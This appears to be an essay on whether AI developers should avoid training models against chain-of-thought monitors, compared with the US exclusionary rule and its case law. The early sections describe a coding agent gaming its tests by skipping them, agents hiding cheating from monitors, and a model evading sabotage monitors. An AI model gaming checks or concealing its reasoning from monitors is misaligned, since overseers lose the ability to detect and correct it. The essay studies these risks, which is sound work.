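# Should Oversight Signals Be Barred from Training to Keep Them Informative?

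## The ban on training against monitors, and the legal comparison

Companies that build advanced AI systems monitor them for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning the systems write out before they act. Many researchers hold that developers must never reward or punish a model in training for what its reasoning contains, though they may read the reasoning and respond to it in other ways. They fear that a model trained to produce innocent-looking reasoning will produce it even when it goes on to misbehave. American criminal law has a similar rule, under which judges keep some reliable evidence from the jury, and lawyers have long argued over whether the rule does more good than harm.

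*Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a case from OpenAI's training of a coding agent, a model that can read and edit files. OpenAI gave the agent partly written software and instructed it to make all the automated tests pass. In one attempt, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it could add a two-line function to the test settings to make the testing program skip every test. It noted, "This should skip all tests," and then made the edit, which would keep any test from failing.

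The developer now has something close to a confession. Engineers can discard the attempt or block the edit before it takes effect. They can fix the task so that skipping tests no longer earns points, as OpenAI's staff did when two tricks of this sort spread through nearly all of the training tasks. They can keep the transcript and study where the habit came from. They can also take points off the agent's score for having written the sentence, so that training makes such sentences rarer. The ban forbids this last response, although it looks like the obvious one.

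### How developers train and watch a model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader only counts failing tests, the model can earn the same score by disabling the tests as by fixing the software, and disabling them is less work. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well through a shortcut the task's designers did not intend.

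The models discussed here write out intermediate steps, often at great length, before they answer or act. This text is called the chain of thought. A monitor is anything that reads a model's behaviour, reasoning or internal activity and scores it for misbehaviour. It can be an ordinary language model prompted to do this. For example, OpenAI used GPT-4o, a chat model, to read the reasoning of a stronger model during training.

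As a model processes text, each layer of its network computes numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses those numbers to estimate whether some property, such as deception, is present. Engineers fit it on labelled examples, such as passages where they already know whether the model was lying. A probe could in principle detect something that the model never puts into words.

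Let R be the score for the result of an attempt, and let m be how suspicious a monitor finds the reasoning behind it. Training on outcomes alone increases R, while training against the monitor increases R − λm, where λ is the weight given to suspicion. The training ban keeps λ at zero, so developers can observe m but not train on it. Because m measures only how the reasoning looks to the monitor, an agent can lower it either by no longer skipping tests or by skipping them while writing about something else. In the second case, the agent also keeps the R it got by cheating.

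### Why written reasoning carries information

This matters only if the model uses its chain of thought to reason. The main argument that it does comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers, many of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each token (a word or a piece of one) up through a fixed stack of layers. Information travels only from lower layers to higher ones, so a result computed near the top can return to the bottom for further work only if the model writes a token and then reads it as input. Any long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through text at some point, and the chain of thought serves as the model's working memory, much as paper does for someone doing long division.

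Even if a model must write something down, people may not be able to read it. Korbak and colleagues base their case for legibility on the fact that models learn language from human writing and by default go on using words much as humans do. But a model could in theory give its tokens private meanings. It could also write out only the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest in its activations.

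The argument from working memory also applies only to tasks hard enough to require thinking out loud. On easier tasks a model may still do so, and Korbak and colleagues treat this propensity as a separate and less robust reason why monitoring works. The skipped tests look like a case of propensity, since two lines of code take little planning and a capable model could probably have added them without announcing it. As Korbak and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far depends on need and how much on propensity. The difference matters a good deal for the ban because a propensity should be easier to train away than a need.

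Developers' training methods have also helped keep reasoning models' written reasoning candid. When developers score only the outcome, training shapes the reasoning only through its effect on that outcome. The reasoning can then include things that would lower the score if they appeared in the final answer, such as a plan to cheat. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company's main bet on monitoring rests on this principle, because training gives a model no direct incentive to hide anything in reasoning that nobody supervises.

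In 2025, OpenAI compared a monitor that saw only an agent's actions with one that also saw its reasoning. The monitor with access to the reasoning was far more effective, and the actions-only monitor caught almost nothing that the other missed. That December, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reached the same conclusion about newer models such as GPT-5 Thinking.

Chain-of-thought monitoring has since become less reliable at OpenAI, which tries to keep the ban. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it could sometimes get past the company's monitors on sabotage tasks. Most of that evidence comes from tests in which the testers told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows ability more than inclination. According to Pachocki, one cause is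 that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. He also says that models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything.

The design of the network may be changing too. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite press reports that Astra uses a "looped" transformer, which can run text through the same layers repeatedly and so do more computation before it has to write. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. If the reports are right, they weaken the working-memory argument, which assumes a fixed stack of layers. A ban on training against monitors addresses none of this and at best removes one of several causes of declining monitorability.

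### The wording of the ban and who endorses it

The warning is older than reasoning models. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons for pessimism. Item 27 concerns detectors of "unaligned" thoughts, meaning thoughts at odds with what the designers want. Yudkowsky predicted that optimising against such a detector would work partly in favour of better thoughts and partly in favour of bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The item ends: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Yudkowsky didn't estimate the size of each effect, and much of the later dispute is about their proportions.

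In March 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned the warning into a prohibition in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. He argued that developers may train an AI on its output, but never on the method that produced it or on what they find by analysing that method, because they rely on the analysis to learn that the model is misbehaving, and training on it teaches the model to defeat it. The ban therefore covers probes as well as written reasoning.

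The ban also covers much more than the monitor's score. Mowshowitz counts any use of a monitor's findings that affects the monitored model or another one as forbidden pressure. On that reading, OpenAI's engineers applied a little of it when they repaired their training tasks, because they could block only the tricks they had noticed, and tricks that escaped the monitor still earned reward. OpenAI's researchers raised this possibility themselves but had found no evidence of it. Lawyers would call such a repair derivative use, meaning that the barred signal guides some other step.

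Even a developer that never trains on a monitor's findings cannot eliminate the training pressure on a model's chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training a model to give answers that look good can also change its reasoning. They wrote that it was an open question how much of this pressure a chain of thought can take before it stops being informative.

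The developers have endorsed a milder rule than Mowshowitz's. After experiments in which penalised agents kept cheating where the monitor could not see it, OpenAI advised against "strong" supervision of the chain of thought until researchers understood it better, and urged extreme caution even with light supervision. Pachocki writes that the company has "strived to maintain" a rule of not supervising the reasoning. It hid the raw reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning product, from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable. The evidence for Anthropic is second-hand, from a post Mowshowitz reproduces in which Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, says that Anthropic has declared the same policy.

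The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (January 2026) comes closest to a common position. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Forum, a nonprofit, in 2023, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The brief recommends: "All else equal, prefer not to train CoTs [chains of thought] to 'look nice.'" The Forum adds that other considerations may override this advice. For example, it says that process supervision, which scores the steps of the reasoning as well as the result, could turn out to be the right approach even if it makes models harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues would accept a similar trade if the gain in good behaviour were dramatic and the loss of monitorability small.

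A blog post presents the ban on training against monitors as absolute, but the industry's guidance treats it as a rebuttable presumption. The guidance has no equivalent norm for probes, and some researchers think training on internal signals could be worth the risk.

### The exclusionary rule and two reasons for excluding evidence

The training ban resembles the exclusionary rule in the United States, which stops prosecutors from using evidence from an unconstitutional search to prove guilt at trial. If police search a flat without the warrant they needed and find a stolen gun, the jury never hears of it, and a guilty defendant may go free. The rule excludes the gun even though it is informative, unlike the many rules of evidence that exclude material that could mislead a jury, such as rumour. It bars only the gun's use to prove guilt at trial, and courts allow several other uses. Developers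 who adopt the training ban likewise accept that a model's reasoning is informative and rule out one way of using it.

The usual justification for the rule, and the one American courts now rely on, is deterrence. If an illegal search cannot help to convict anyone, officers have less reason to carry one out. The exclusion is meant to improve how officers gather evidence in later cases.

A different justification, the signal-preservation rationale, is that barring some uses of evidence keeps people producing evidence worth having. Patients would tell a therapist less if they expected their words to be read out in court. On this argument, a law that keeps those words out of court loses little, because without the protection the patient would not have spoken. Lawmakers have used similar reasoning for repairs after an accident and for safety reports by pilots.

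Advocates of the training ban nearly always argue in this second way. Mowshowitz and Pachocki both defend leaving reasoning unsupervised on the grounds that it stays informative only while nobody scores it. The deterrence argument fits less easily, since reading a model's reasoning is not an offence and there is no illegal search to discourage. But a version of it applies to developers. Penalising bad thoughts makes a system look better immediately, and Mowshowitz observes that other people bear many of the long-term harms. A developer that cannot benefit from making reasoning look better has more reason to fix the tasks that reward cheating. It is less clear whether a company can deter itself with a rule it wrote.

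The legal evidence applies only partly to models, because a patient stays quiet when she expects her words to be used in court, whereas a model in training need not anticipate anything. Some of the model's attempts happen to contain less incriminating text, those attempts score better, and the algorithm makes similar ones more common. Studies of officers and patients are therefore better evidence about the developer's staff, who do anticipate consequences, than about the model. This difference between people and models may shrink. Korbak and colleagues expect that future models may work out that someone reads their reasoning, and may then hold back without being trained to.

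### Who plays which part

| Part in a criminal case | Who or what plays it in the AI case | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Police, who gather the evidence | The developer, through its monitor | Reading the reasoning breaks no rule |
| Suspect | The model in training | The developer made the suspect and can alter it |
| Evidence | The chain of thought, or a probe's reading | The suspect generates it in the course of the act |
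| Court, which decides what may count | The developer, which decides what enters the training score | No separate judge, and no defence lawyer |
| Sentence | The change to the model's weights | It also changes the evidence in later cases |

The developer writes the rule, gathers the evidence, decides whether it can be used and carries out the sentence. In a criminal trial, the defence lawyer has every reason to discover an illegal search and ask the judge to exclude what it produced. No one plays that role for a model, so if a monitor's verdict leaks into the training score, someone inside the company has to notice. This is a practical worry. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* concerns a leak that affected around 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, at least the second such incident at Anthropic.

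Outsiders see little of this. Davies and Bearman audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish against five indicators of whether monitoring still works, including how legible the reasoning is and what share of harmful behaviour monitors miss. None of the three companies reports all five, and what they do report rests largely on their own private evaluations. Davies and Bearman want qualified third parties to read the raw reasoning, as the evaluator METR has done in a pilot with several developers. They doubt that embarrassment is enough to restrain developers. OpenAI disclosed that Astra was less monitorable, drew heavy criticism for it, and still released the model.

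A developer that holds all these roles does have one motive that a police force lacks, because it loses a tool it needs if it ruins its own monitor. Mowshowitz argues that reliable agents are so commercially valuable that firms should, for selfish reasons, pay a good deal to keep their models' reasoning honest. That may be optimistic about firms in a race, but it means the ban does not depend on altruism alone.

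How far the legal comparison can justify the ban depends on three effects of exclusion. The first is whether it changes behaviour, so that officers search lawfully and developers fix a faulty task instead of just making the reasoning look better. The second is whether it keeps the signal informative, so that patients keep talking and an agent about to skip the tests still writes that it will. The third is how much harm it allows, both when guilty defendants go free and when developers leave misbehaviour in place that they saw and could have trained away.

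## What American courts say exclusion is for

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. Police normally need a warrant from a judge to search a home, and the judge may issue one only if they show probable cause, roughly a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The Amendment does not specify what courts should do with evidence that police obtain by breaking these rules. The Supreme Court had to decide that itself, and between 1914 and 1984 it largely replaced its first answer with a different one.

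### From a right to a deterrent

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the first answer in *Weeks v. United States* (1914). Officers had entered Fremont Weeks's house with a key that a neighbour showed them, taken his papers, and returned with a US marshal to take more. They had no warrant and too little information to get one. Weeks asked for the papers back, but the trial court let the prosecution use them. The justices held unanimously that this was an error. If the government could take letters this way and use them against their owner, they wrote, the Fourth Amendment's protection "is of no value". They reasoned that the Amendment bound courts as well as marshals, and that a judge who admitted the letters would be approving the seizure. This argument does not depend on whether the ruling changes how officers behave.

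*Weeks* covered only federal officers. In 1949 the Court held that the states had to respect the Fourth Amendment too, but it let them choose how to enforce it, and many went on admitting illegally seized evidence until the Court ended the practice in *Mapp v. Ohio* in 1961. Justice Tom Clark's opinion described how three Cleveland police officers came to Dollree Mapp's house after hearing that someone was hiding there. They forced a door, kept her lawyer out, waved what the Court took to be a false warrant, handcuffed her and searched the house. Ohio then convicted her of possessing obscene books and pictures.

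Clark's majority opinion threw out the evidence and gave several reasons without ranking them. He treated exclusion as an essential part of the constitutional right, much as in *Weeks*. He also called it a "deterrent safeguard", a phrase the ABA Journal's *June 19, 1961* highlights, and said it preserved "judicial integrity", meaning that courts should not become partners in lawbreaking by using the evidence it produces. Benjamin Cardozo, as a New York judge in 1926, had objected to letting a criminal go free "because the constable has blundered". Clark answered that "it is the law that sets him free." According to Cleveland State University's *Mapp v. Ohio*, the decision immediately imposed the exclusionary rule on half the states.

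These reasons supported different outcomes in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Calandra* (1974). Federal agents had searched John Calandra's machine-tool company in Cleveland for gambling records. They found none, but one agent found and took a card suggesting that the victim in a separate loan-sharking inquiry had been making payments to Calandra. A grand jury, the panel that decides whether to charge someone, summoned Calandra to ask about what the agents had taken. A lower court found the search unlawful and ruled that he did not have to answer.

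Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, said that exclusion was not Calandra's personal right. If it had been, it is hard to see why he should lose it in front of a grand jury. Powell called the rule "a judicially created remedy" that protected everyone's Fourth Amendment rights by deterring the police. In his view, the agents' wrong was complete once they had searched the company, and questioning Calandra about what they found was not a new wrong. Powell therefore had to ask only how much more the rule would deter police if grand jury witnesses could invoke it. He expected very little added deterrence, because prosecutors seldom seek charges when they cannot hope to convict, and exclusion at trial already makes conviction unlikely. Hearings on whether to exclude evidence would also delay investigations. Calandra's challenge had already delayed his testimony by almost two and a half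 years.

### Weighing deterrence against lost evidence

Ten years later, in *United States v. Leon* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to the trial itself. Judges were to decide whether to exclude evidence from the prosecution's main case by "weighing the costs and benefits." The benefit is any deterrence that exclusion adds, and the cost is that juries do not see reliable evidence, so some guilty defendants go free or get lighter sentences in plea bargains. Exclusion must deter appreciably, and the deterrence must outweigh this harm. The Court still stated the test this way in a 2016 decision quoted in the Alameda County District Attorney's *The Cost-Benefit Analysis*.

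The case began in 1981, when an informant of unproven reliability told police in Burbank, California, that two people were selling drugs from their home. The informant had seen a sale there about five months earlier. Officers watched that house and others, and an experienced investigator, Cyril Rombach, wrote up the results in a warrant application that several prosecutors reviewed. A judge signed the warrant, and officers found large quantities of drugs in the searches. A second judge later ruled that the first should not have signed, because the tip was close to stale and what the officers had seen was as consistent with innocence as with guilt. The second judge had no doubt that Rombach had acted in good faith.

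Justice Byron White, writing for six justices, accepted that the search was unconstitutional but admitted the evidence. He reasoned that an officer who reasonably relies on a warrant signed by a judge has done all that the law asks, so excluding the evidence could not improve that officer's conduct. It would also do little to deter the judge who made the mistake, who has no stake in the conviction. White kept exclusion for cases where the officer lied to the judge or was reckless about the truth, where the judge simply approved what the police wanted, or where the application or warrant was so plainly defective that no reasonable officer would trust it.

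Justice William Brennan, dissenting, objected that White had weighed the harm exclusion does in all cases against its benefit only in cases where police had made reasonable mistakes. Brennan also thought White was wrong to blame the exclusionary rule for that harm. If the Burbank police had obeyed the Fourth Amendment, they would not have searched the houses and would have had no drugs to show a jury. On this view, some criminals go free because of the Amendment itself, and the exclusionary rule only makes the government obey it.

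Brennan's second argument does not apply easily to a training ban. A developer already has the confession lawfully when it decides whether to train on it, so any misbehaviour that developers leave in place because of the ban counts against it. The ban's defenders could use Brennan's reply only by showing that the confessions would stop without the ban, so that developers would lose the evidence either way. That claim is the signal-preservation rationale, which needs separate evidence.

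In *Hudson v. Michigan*, Justice Antonin Scalia (2006) applied the test to a breach that had little to do with finding evidence. Police who search a home must normally knock, announce themselves and give the occupants a chance to open the door. At Booker Hudson's home they announced themselves, waited perhaps three to five seconds and opened the unlocked door. They had a valid warrant for drugs and guns, and found cocaine in Hudson's pocket and a loaded gun in the chair where he was sitting.

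Scalia reasoned that the duty to knock protects people from violence, broken doors and the indignity of strangers walking in on them undressed, but has never protected an interest in keeping police away from evidence described in a warrant. Officers also have little to gain by ignoring the duty, because the law already excuses them when they reasonably suspect that the occupants will destroy evidence or fight back. Scalia therefore saw no need for a deterrent as strong as exclusion. According to the Federalist Society's account of the case, the majority thought that civil suits and internal police discipline could deter violations.

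Justice Stephen Breyer replied that the majority had removed the strongest legal incentive to knock. He added that the drawbacks Scalia described come with every use of the exclusionary rule, so they are an argument against the rule itself. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, also titled *Hudson v. Michigan* (2006), made much the same point about how far the majority's reasoning could extend.

### Careless record-keeping and the Ginsburg dissent

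In July 2004, Bennie Dean Herring went to the sheriff's department in Coffee County, Alabama, to get something from his impounded truck. An investigator, Mark Anderson, had a clerk check for warrants, and neighbouring Dale County reported an active one. Anderson followed Herring as he drove away, arrested him, and found methamphetamine in his pocket and a pistol in his vehicle. Within 10 to 15 minutes, the Dale County clerk had discovered that the court had recalled the warrant five months earlier, but nobody had updated the sheriff's database.

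In *Herring v. United States* (2009), five U.S. Supreme Court justices allowed the drugs and the gun to be used as evidence. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that, to trigger exclusion, police conduct must be "sufficiently deliberate that exclusion can meaningfully deter it", and culpable enough that the deterrence is worth the harm to the justice system. This standard covers deliberate, reckless and grossly negligent conduct, and sometimes "recurring or systemic negligence", but it did not cover a single clerical error in another county. Roberts did not deny that exclusion might make clerks more careful, but he thought the improvement would be too small to justify letting guilty people go.

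The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *Herring v. United States* (2009) observed that the ruling might only add small record-keeping errors to a list of exceptions, but that Roberts had used much broader language than that required.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, focused more on the people who ran the record system than on Anderson or the clerk. The Dale County sheriff's database had no electronic link to the court clerk's office in the same building. When a court recalled a warrant, someone had to find the paper copy in one of two or three places, return it to the clerk and correct the database by hand. The evidence showed no routine checks for accuracy. A sheriff who loses cases because of stale entries has a reason to fix such a system, and Ginsburg thought this one could obviously be improved. She compared exclusion to negligence law, which encourages people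 to take care by making them pay for the harm their carelessness causes. It also leads employers to supervise their staff more closely.

Ginsburg also doubted that anything besides exclusion would give police enough incentive to keep accurate records. The law shielded Anderson from a suit for damages, the department was not liable for its employees' negligence, and it might be impossible to find out who had forgotten to make the entry. The government argued that police already want accurate records because needless arrests waste time and endanger officers. Ginsburg replied that Anderson had wanted to arrest Herring and had searched the records for a justification. Roberts had said that courts would exclude evidence when a department had been reckless with its records, but Ginsburg doubted that a defendant without money could audit a police database to prove recklessness.

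Brennan had made a similar argument in *Leon*. He saw exclusion mainly as a reason for police departments to train their officers, and only secondarily as a lesson for the officer who loses a case. He predicted that departments would now teach officers to rely on any signed warrant. White expected training to continue much as before, because officers would still need a reasonable knowledge of the law to benefit from the good-faith exception. Much of the disagreement in both cases is about whether managers respond to exclusion, since it can reduce honest errors if they do but does little about them if only the person who made the mistake can learn from it.

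Ginsburg's version of deterrence suits AI developers better than one that depends on catching a wrongdoer, because developers are organisations with managers. When a monitor's verdict leaks into a training score by accident, the cause is likely to resemble the Dale County database error more than the raid on Mapp's house. Under Roberts's test, a court would probably excuse a first leak as isolated negligence and treat repeated leaks, such as Anthropic's, more severely. On Ginsburg's reasoning, the developer should face a consequence the first time, perhaps having to retrain the affected model, since that gives managers a reason to prevent the next leak.

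### How far exclusion reaches

Excluding a piece of evidence would achieve little if police could still use other evidence it led them to. The Court faced this problem in 1920, after federal officers had gone without authority to the Silverthorne family's lumber company and taken every paper they could find. A judge ordered the papers returned, but the government had made copies and used what it had learned to demand the originals by subpoena. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that illegally acquired evidence "shall not be used at all".

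Lawyers call further evidence that police find through an illegal search the fruit of the poisonous tree. Suppose police search a flat without a warrant and find a stolen gun and the key to a storage locker, which holds more guns. Courts would normally exclude the guns in the locker too. Powell explained in *Calandra* that exclusion at a criminal trial must extend to evidence found this way if it is to deter misconduct.

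Courts make exceptions when the link between the search and the later evidence is missing or weak. They admit the guns in the locker if the police also learned of them from an independent source, such as a witness who had no connection with the search. Under the doctrine of inevitable discovery, they also admit the guns if the police would have found them lawfully anyway. Under both exceptions, the police lose what they gained from the illegal search but end up no worse off than if they had never made it. Courts may also decide that the link is too remote, which lawyers call attenuation. The U.S. Supreme Court once let a witness testify although police had identified the witness through an unconstitutional search. In *Hudson v. Michigan*, the Court extended attenuation to cases where exclusion would not serve the interest that the broken rule protects.

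Other limits on exclusion depend on how the government uses the evidence. Prosecutors may put excluded evidence before a grand jury, and they may also use it to impeach a defendant, which means challenging the truth of his testimony. If the owner of the flat tells the jury that he has never had a gun, prosecutors may ask him about the one the police took. Courts have also allowed the government to use illegally seized evidence in deportation hearings and some civil cases.

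Only a person whose own rights the police violated can ask a court to exclude the evidence, and this rule can matter more than the good-faith exception. In *Leon*, the police found about four pounds of cocaine and over a thousand methaqualone tablets in a condominium. The trial judge ruled that none of the defendants had enough of a privacy interest there to object, so the prosecution could have used most of the drugs even if the Supreme Court had rejected the good-faith exception.

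Mowshowitz's version of the training ban is close to Holmes's rule, while the milder industry version allows more derivative use. The legal exceptions suggest how to decide some of the cases between them. If engineers who haven't read an agent's reasoning notice that it has edited the test settings, they have an independent source and can penalise the edit. If they learned of the edit from the reasoning, but a routine check of the settings would have exposed it, they can appeal to inevitable discovery.

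The comparison stops there because a judge asks whether the police profited from a wrong, while a developer needs to know whether the correction will make later reasoning less candid. An excuse that satisfies the judge may not answer the developer's question, since even penalizing only the edit could affect the reasoning.

### The other grounds, and the burden of proof

The majority's focus on deterrence left the older reasons for exclusion to the dissenters. In 1928 Holmes had called it "a less evil that some criminals should escape" than that the government should act dishonourably. Brennan argued in *Calandra* that judges had created the rule to avoid taking part in official lawbreaking and to assure the public that the government would not profit from it. Ginsburg repeated both points in 2009. Unlike deterrence, these reasons explain why many people would object if a court convicted Weeks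 with stolen letters, even if they knew that no marshal would steal letters again.

White answered in *Leon* that the question of integrity is essentially the same as the question of deterrence, so courts do nothing wrong by admitting evidence if this does not encourage further violations. That argument seems inadequate, because a person can refuse to profit from a past theft without expecting the refusal to prevent another. White argued more convincingly that concern for integrity can also favor admitting evidence, since the public may lose respect for courts that free guilty people because of minor mistakes. A strict principle of integrity would also rule out most of the permitted uses, since a prosecutor who impeaches a defendant with stolen papers profits from the theft too. Brennan was willing to accept much of that consequence, but the majority was not, and Roberts dismissed Ginsburg's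 broader view of the rule in a footnote.

Neither ground does much to support the training ban. Its defenders do not usually argue that a model has a right to have its reasoning go unpunished, and the integrity ground requires an earlier wrong, which the developer has not committed. The ban therefore has to be justified by its consequences. The search cases do not provide a signal-preservation rationale either, because they mostly concern what White called "inherently trustworthy tangible evidence". Unlike a model's chain of thought, the gun in Hudson's chair proves the same thing whatever rule is in force.

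A rule justified by its consequences can lose that justification when the evidence changes. Justice Harry Blackmun, who voted with White, wrote that the decision depended on a prediction about police behaviour, that any such prediction was provisional, and that the Court would have to reconsider if officers began to comply less with the Amendment. Brennan thought it a mistake to make a constitutional protection depend on guesswork. He also saw that when nobody has good data, the side with the burden of proof loses. White quoted the Court's 1976 remark that no researcher had established whether the exclusionary rule deters, and then narrowed the rule. A judge who put the burden on the rule's opponents could have cited the same lack of evidence to leave the rule intact.

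Developers can replace guesses with data more easily than the Court could, because they can train one copy of a model against a monitor and compare it with a copy that wasn't. Nobody could run that experiment on American police forces, and Blackmun noted that the exclusionary rule had made the shortage of evidence worse because researchers had little chance to observe how officers behave without it.

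## Whether exclusion changes what police do

Judges and scholars have been trying to measure the exclusionary rule's effect on police since at least 1949, but illegal searches are hard to count. An illegal search normally comes before a judge only if police find something, prosecutors bring charges and a defence lawyer objects. If the rule works as a deterrent, officers decide against some illegal searches, but nobody records those decisions. Researchers have had to rely on court motions, questionnaires, interviews and, more recently, police records of traffic stops.

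### Before and after *Mapp*

*Mapp v. Ohio* looks like a natural experiment because it changed the law in about half the states but not in the others. Stuart Nagel tried to use it in 1963 by writing to five people in every state: a police chief, a prosecutor, a judge, a defence lawyer and an official of the American Civil Liberties Union. Of the 250, 113 replied. *Studying the Exclusionary Rule in Search and Seizure* (Oaks, 1970), a review of what was then known about the rule's effects, gives the results. Respondents reported that police had become more careful to search lawfully in 75% of the states that *Mapp* had forced to change, and in 57% of the states that already had the rule.

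The 57% weakens the case for crediting *Mapp*. Police apparently improved in most of the states that already had the rule, so much of the improvement elsewhere probably had another cause, or else respondents liked to report progress. The remaining gap is 18 percentage points, or about four states, in an opinion survey that most recipients didn't answer. Respondents also reported that searches had become less effective in 43% of the newly bound states, against 9% of the others. That suggests police in the newly bound states had changed what they did, although some respondents may just have disliked the ruling.

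Oaks also found an older survey unconvincing. In 1949 Justice Frank Murphy wrote to 38 large cities to ask how they trained officers in search law. He received 26 replies, described 11 of them, and declared that the better training in states with the rule was a "positive demonstration" that the rule worked. Oaks objected that training is only a first step, and that someone still has to find out whether trained officers search differently.

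Comparing states at a single moment has another flaw. California's highest court adopted the rule on its own in 1955 because, it said, other remedies had "completely failed" to make police obey the constitution. If other states acted for similar reasons, the states with the rule may have started with the worst policing, and a comparison would make the rule look useless even if it helped. A more basic obstacle, identified by Geller (1981) in *Is the Evidence in on the Exclusionary Rule?*, is that nobody had directly measured how police searched before 1961. Geller thought a proper test might have to wait until courts changed or dropped the rule, perhaps in only some places.

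Oaks also collected new figures from Chicago's courts. Illinois had adopted the exclusionary rule long before 1950, so the city's police had had plenty of time to learn it. Yet a student study found that in 1950 judges in the gambling branch court suppressed the evidence against 76% of gambling defendants, none of whom were then convicted. On twelve sample days in 1969, Oaks found that the share for gambling had fallen to 45%, while the share for narcotics had risen from 19% to 33% and the share for carrying a concealed weapon had stayed at about a quarter. Oaks concluded that Chicago's police could not have been serious about obeying search law in these cases, because a serious force would have lost far fewer of them.

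These figures show that police made many illegal searches despite exclusion, but not how many more they would have made without it. The figures also depend heavily on how a city handles its cases. Judges in Chicago dealt with about 1,140 motions to suppress evidence a month, and judges in Washington, D.C., with about 47. Oaks found that Chicago still had about two and a half times as many after adjusting for its much larger number of arrests. But prosecutors in Washington reviewed every case before it reached court and dropped perhaps a tenth of the charges, some because they expected the evidence to be excluded. In Chicago the police filed charges with almost no such review. Two equally lawless police forces could therefore have produced very different numbers. Spiotto (1973), in *Search and Seizure*, concluded that the rule had little effect on how police collected evidence, but this conclusion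 is open to the same doubt because it also relied on motions from Chicago's courts.

Oaks judged that the data gave "little support" to the claim that exclusion discourages illegal searches, and that they did not disprove it either. Some defenders of the rule, such as the law professor Yale Kamisar, thought the lack of evidence mattered less than how badly every alternative worked. Juries seldom award much money against police officers, for example, and prosecutors seldom charge them. Oaks replied that the weakness of the alternatives does not prove that exclusion works. That is a fair point, but it also applies to the article's closing proposal, which is to abolish the rule in search cases and replace it with lawsuits against officers or their employers. Oaks had already acknowledged that no method of controlling illegal searches had proved effective in practice.

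### Asking the officers

For *The Exclusionary Rule and Deterrence* (1987), Orfield interviewed about two dozen narcotics officers in Chicago. They said they usually learned when a judge had thrown out their evidence, and that losing it had made them more careful and more willing to apply for warrants. This is some of the best evidence that the rule affects the people who carry out searches. But the officers were describing their own conduct, and because they specialised in building cases for trial, they had more reason than patrol officers to care what a judge would admit.

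But in Orfield's interviews, 76% of the officers who answered a question about shading the facts to establish probable cause agreed that police do it. An officer who loses a case can get a warrant next time or shade the facts more convincingly, and the officers in the study described both.

Exclusion can deter officers only from searches they know to be illegal. In *Evaluating the Fourth Amendment Exclusionary Rule*, Heffernan and Lovely (1991) gave officers in four police departments in the northeastern United States a questionnaire describing a series of scenarios, then compared their answers with the law. Even extensively trained officers gave wrong answers about a quarter of the time. In at least one scenario, officers also said they would go ahead with an intrusion they believed to be illegal. Better training might reduce the mistakes, but it would do little to stop officers who knowingly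 break the law.

Heffernan and Lovely recommended training together with direct sanctions against officers. But they called exclusion "the least undesirable remedy" for less than egregious violations, and they opposed a general exception for honest mistakes. Their survey could not test that recommendation because all four departments already worked under the exclusionary rule. Written scenarios also leave out the pressures of a real encounter, and some officers may not have wanted to admit that they would break the law.

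### *Arizona v. Gant*

Researchers got a better opportunity in 2009, when the Supreme Court abruptly changed the law on searching cars. By then many police agencies were keeping detailed records of traffic stops, including stops that never led to a trial.

Under a 1981 decision, *New York v. Belton*, police who arrested someone in a vehicle could search almost anywhere inside it without a warrant. Officers in Arizona used this power after arresting Rodney Gant for driving with a suspended licence. One of them later explained the search: "Because the law says we can do it." Singh (2010) saw that honest answer as a sign of how far the power had drifted from its original purposes of protecting officers and preserving evidence.

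*Arizona v. Gant* restricted it. Farb (2009) explained a few days later, in *The United States Supreme Court's Ruling in Arizona v. Gant*, that an arrest now justifies a search of the car only if the arrested person is unsecured and within reach of the passenger compartment, or if the officers reasonably believe that the car contains evidence of the crime that led to the arrest. A driver handcuffed in the back of a patrol car cannot reach into their own car, and officers would not normally expect to find evidence there of driving with a suspended licence.

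*Gant* changed which car searches are unlawful, but exclusion was available for unlawful car searches both before and after the decision. Studies of *Gant* can therefore show how police respond to a new prohibition that exclusion helps to enforce, but they cannot separate the effect of exclusion from the effects of new training, orders from police chiefs, fear of lawsuits or respect for the Court. If police had ignored *Gant*, that would count against deterrence, but their obeying it gives the exclusionary rule only weak support.

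Boldt and Gizzi (2018), in *The Implementation of Supreme Court Precedent*, examined comprehensive records of traffic stops in two states. They used a time-series method, which estimates the existing trend in the number of searches and tests whether it changed after the ruling. Searches that officers justified by an arrest fell sharply, while searches on other grounds rose. Boldt and Gizzi interpreted the rise as officers circumventing the ruling.

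Officers still had several other grounds for searching a car. In June 2009, Police Magazine reminded readers that they could search with the driver's consent, with probable cause, under someone's parole conditions, or to inventory the car after impounding it. An inventory search is supposed to protect the owner's property and the police from accusations of theft, but an officer who arrests a driver and has the car towed can end up searching much the same places as before *Gant*.

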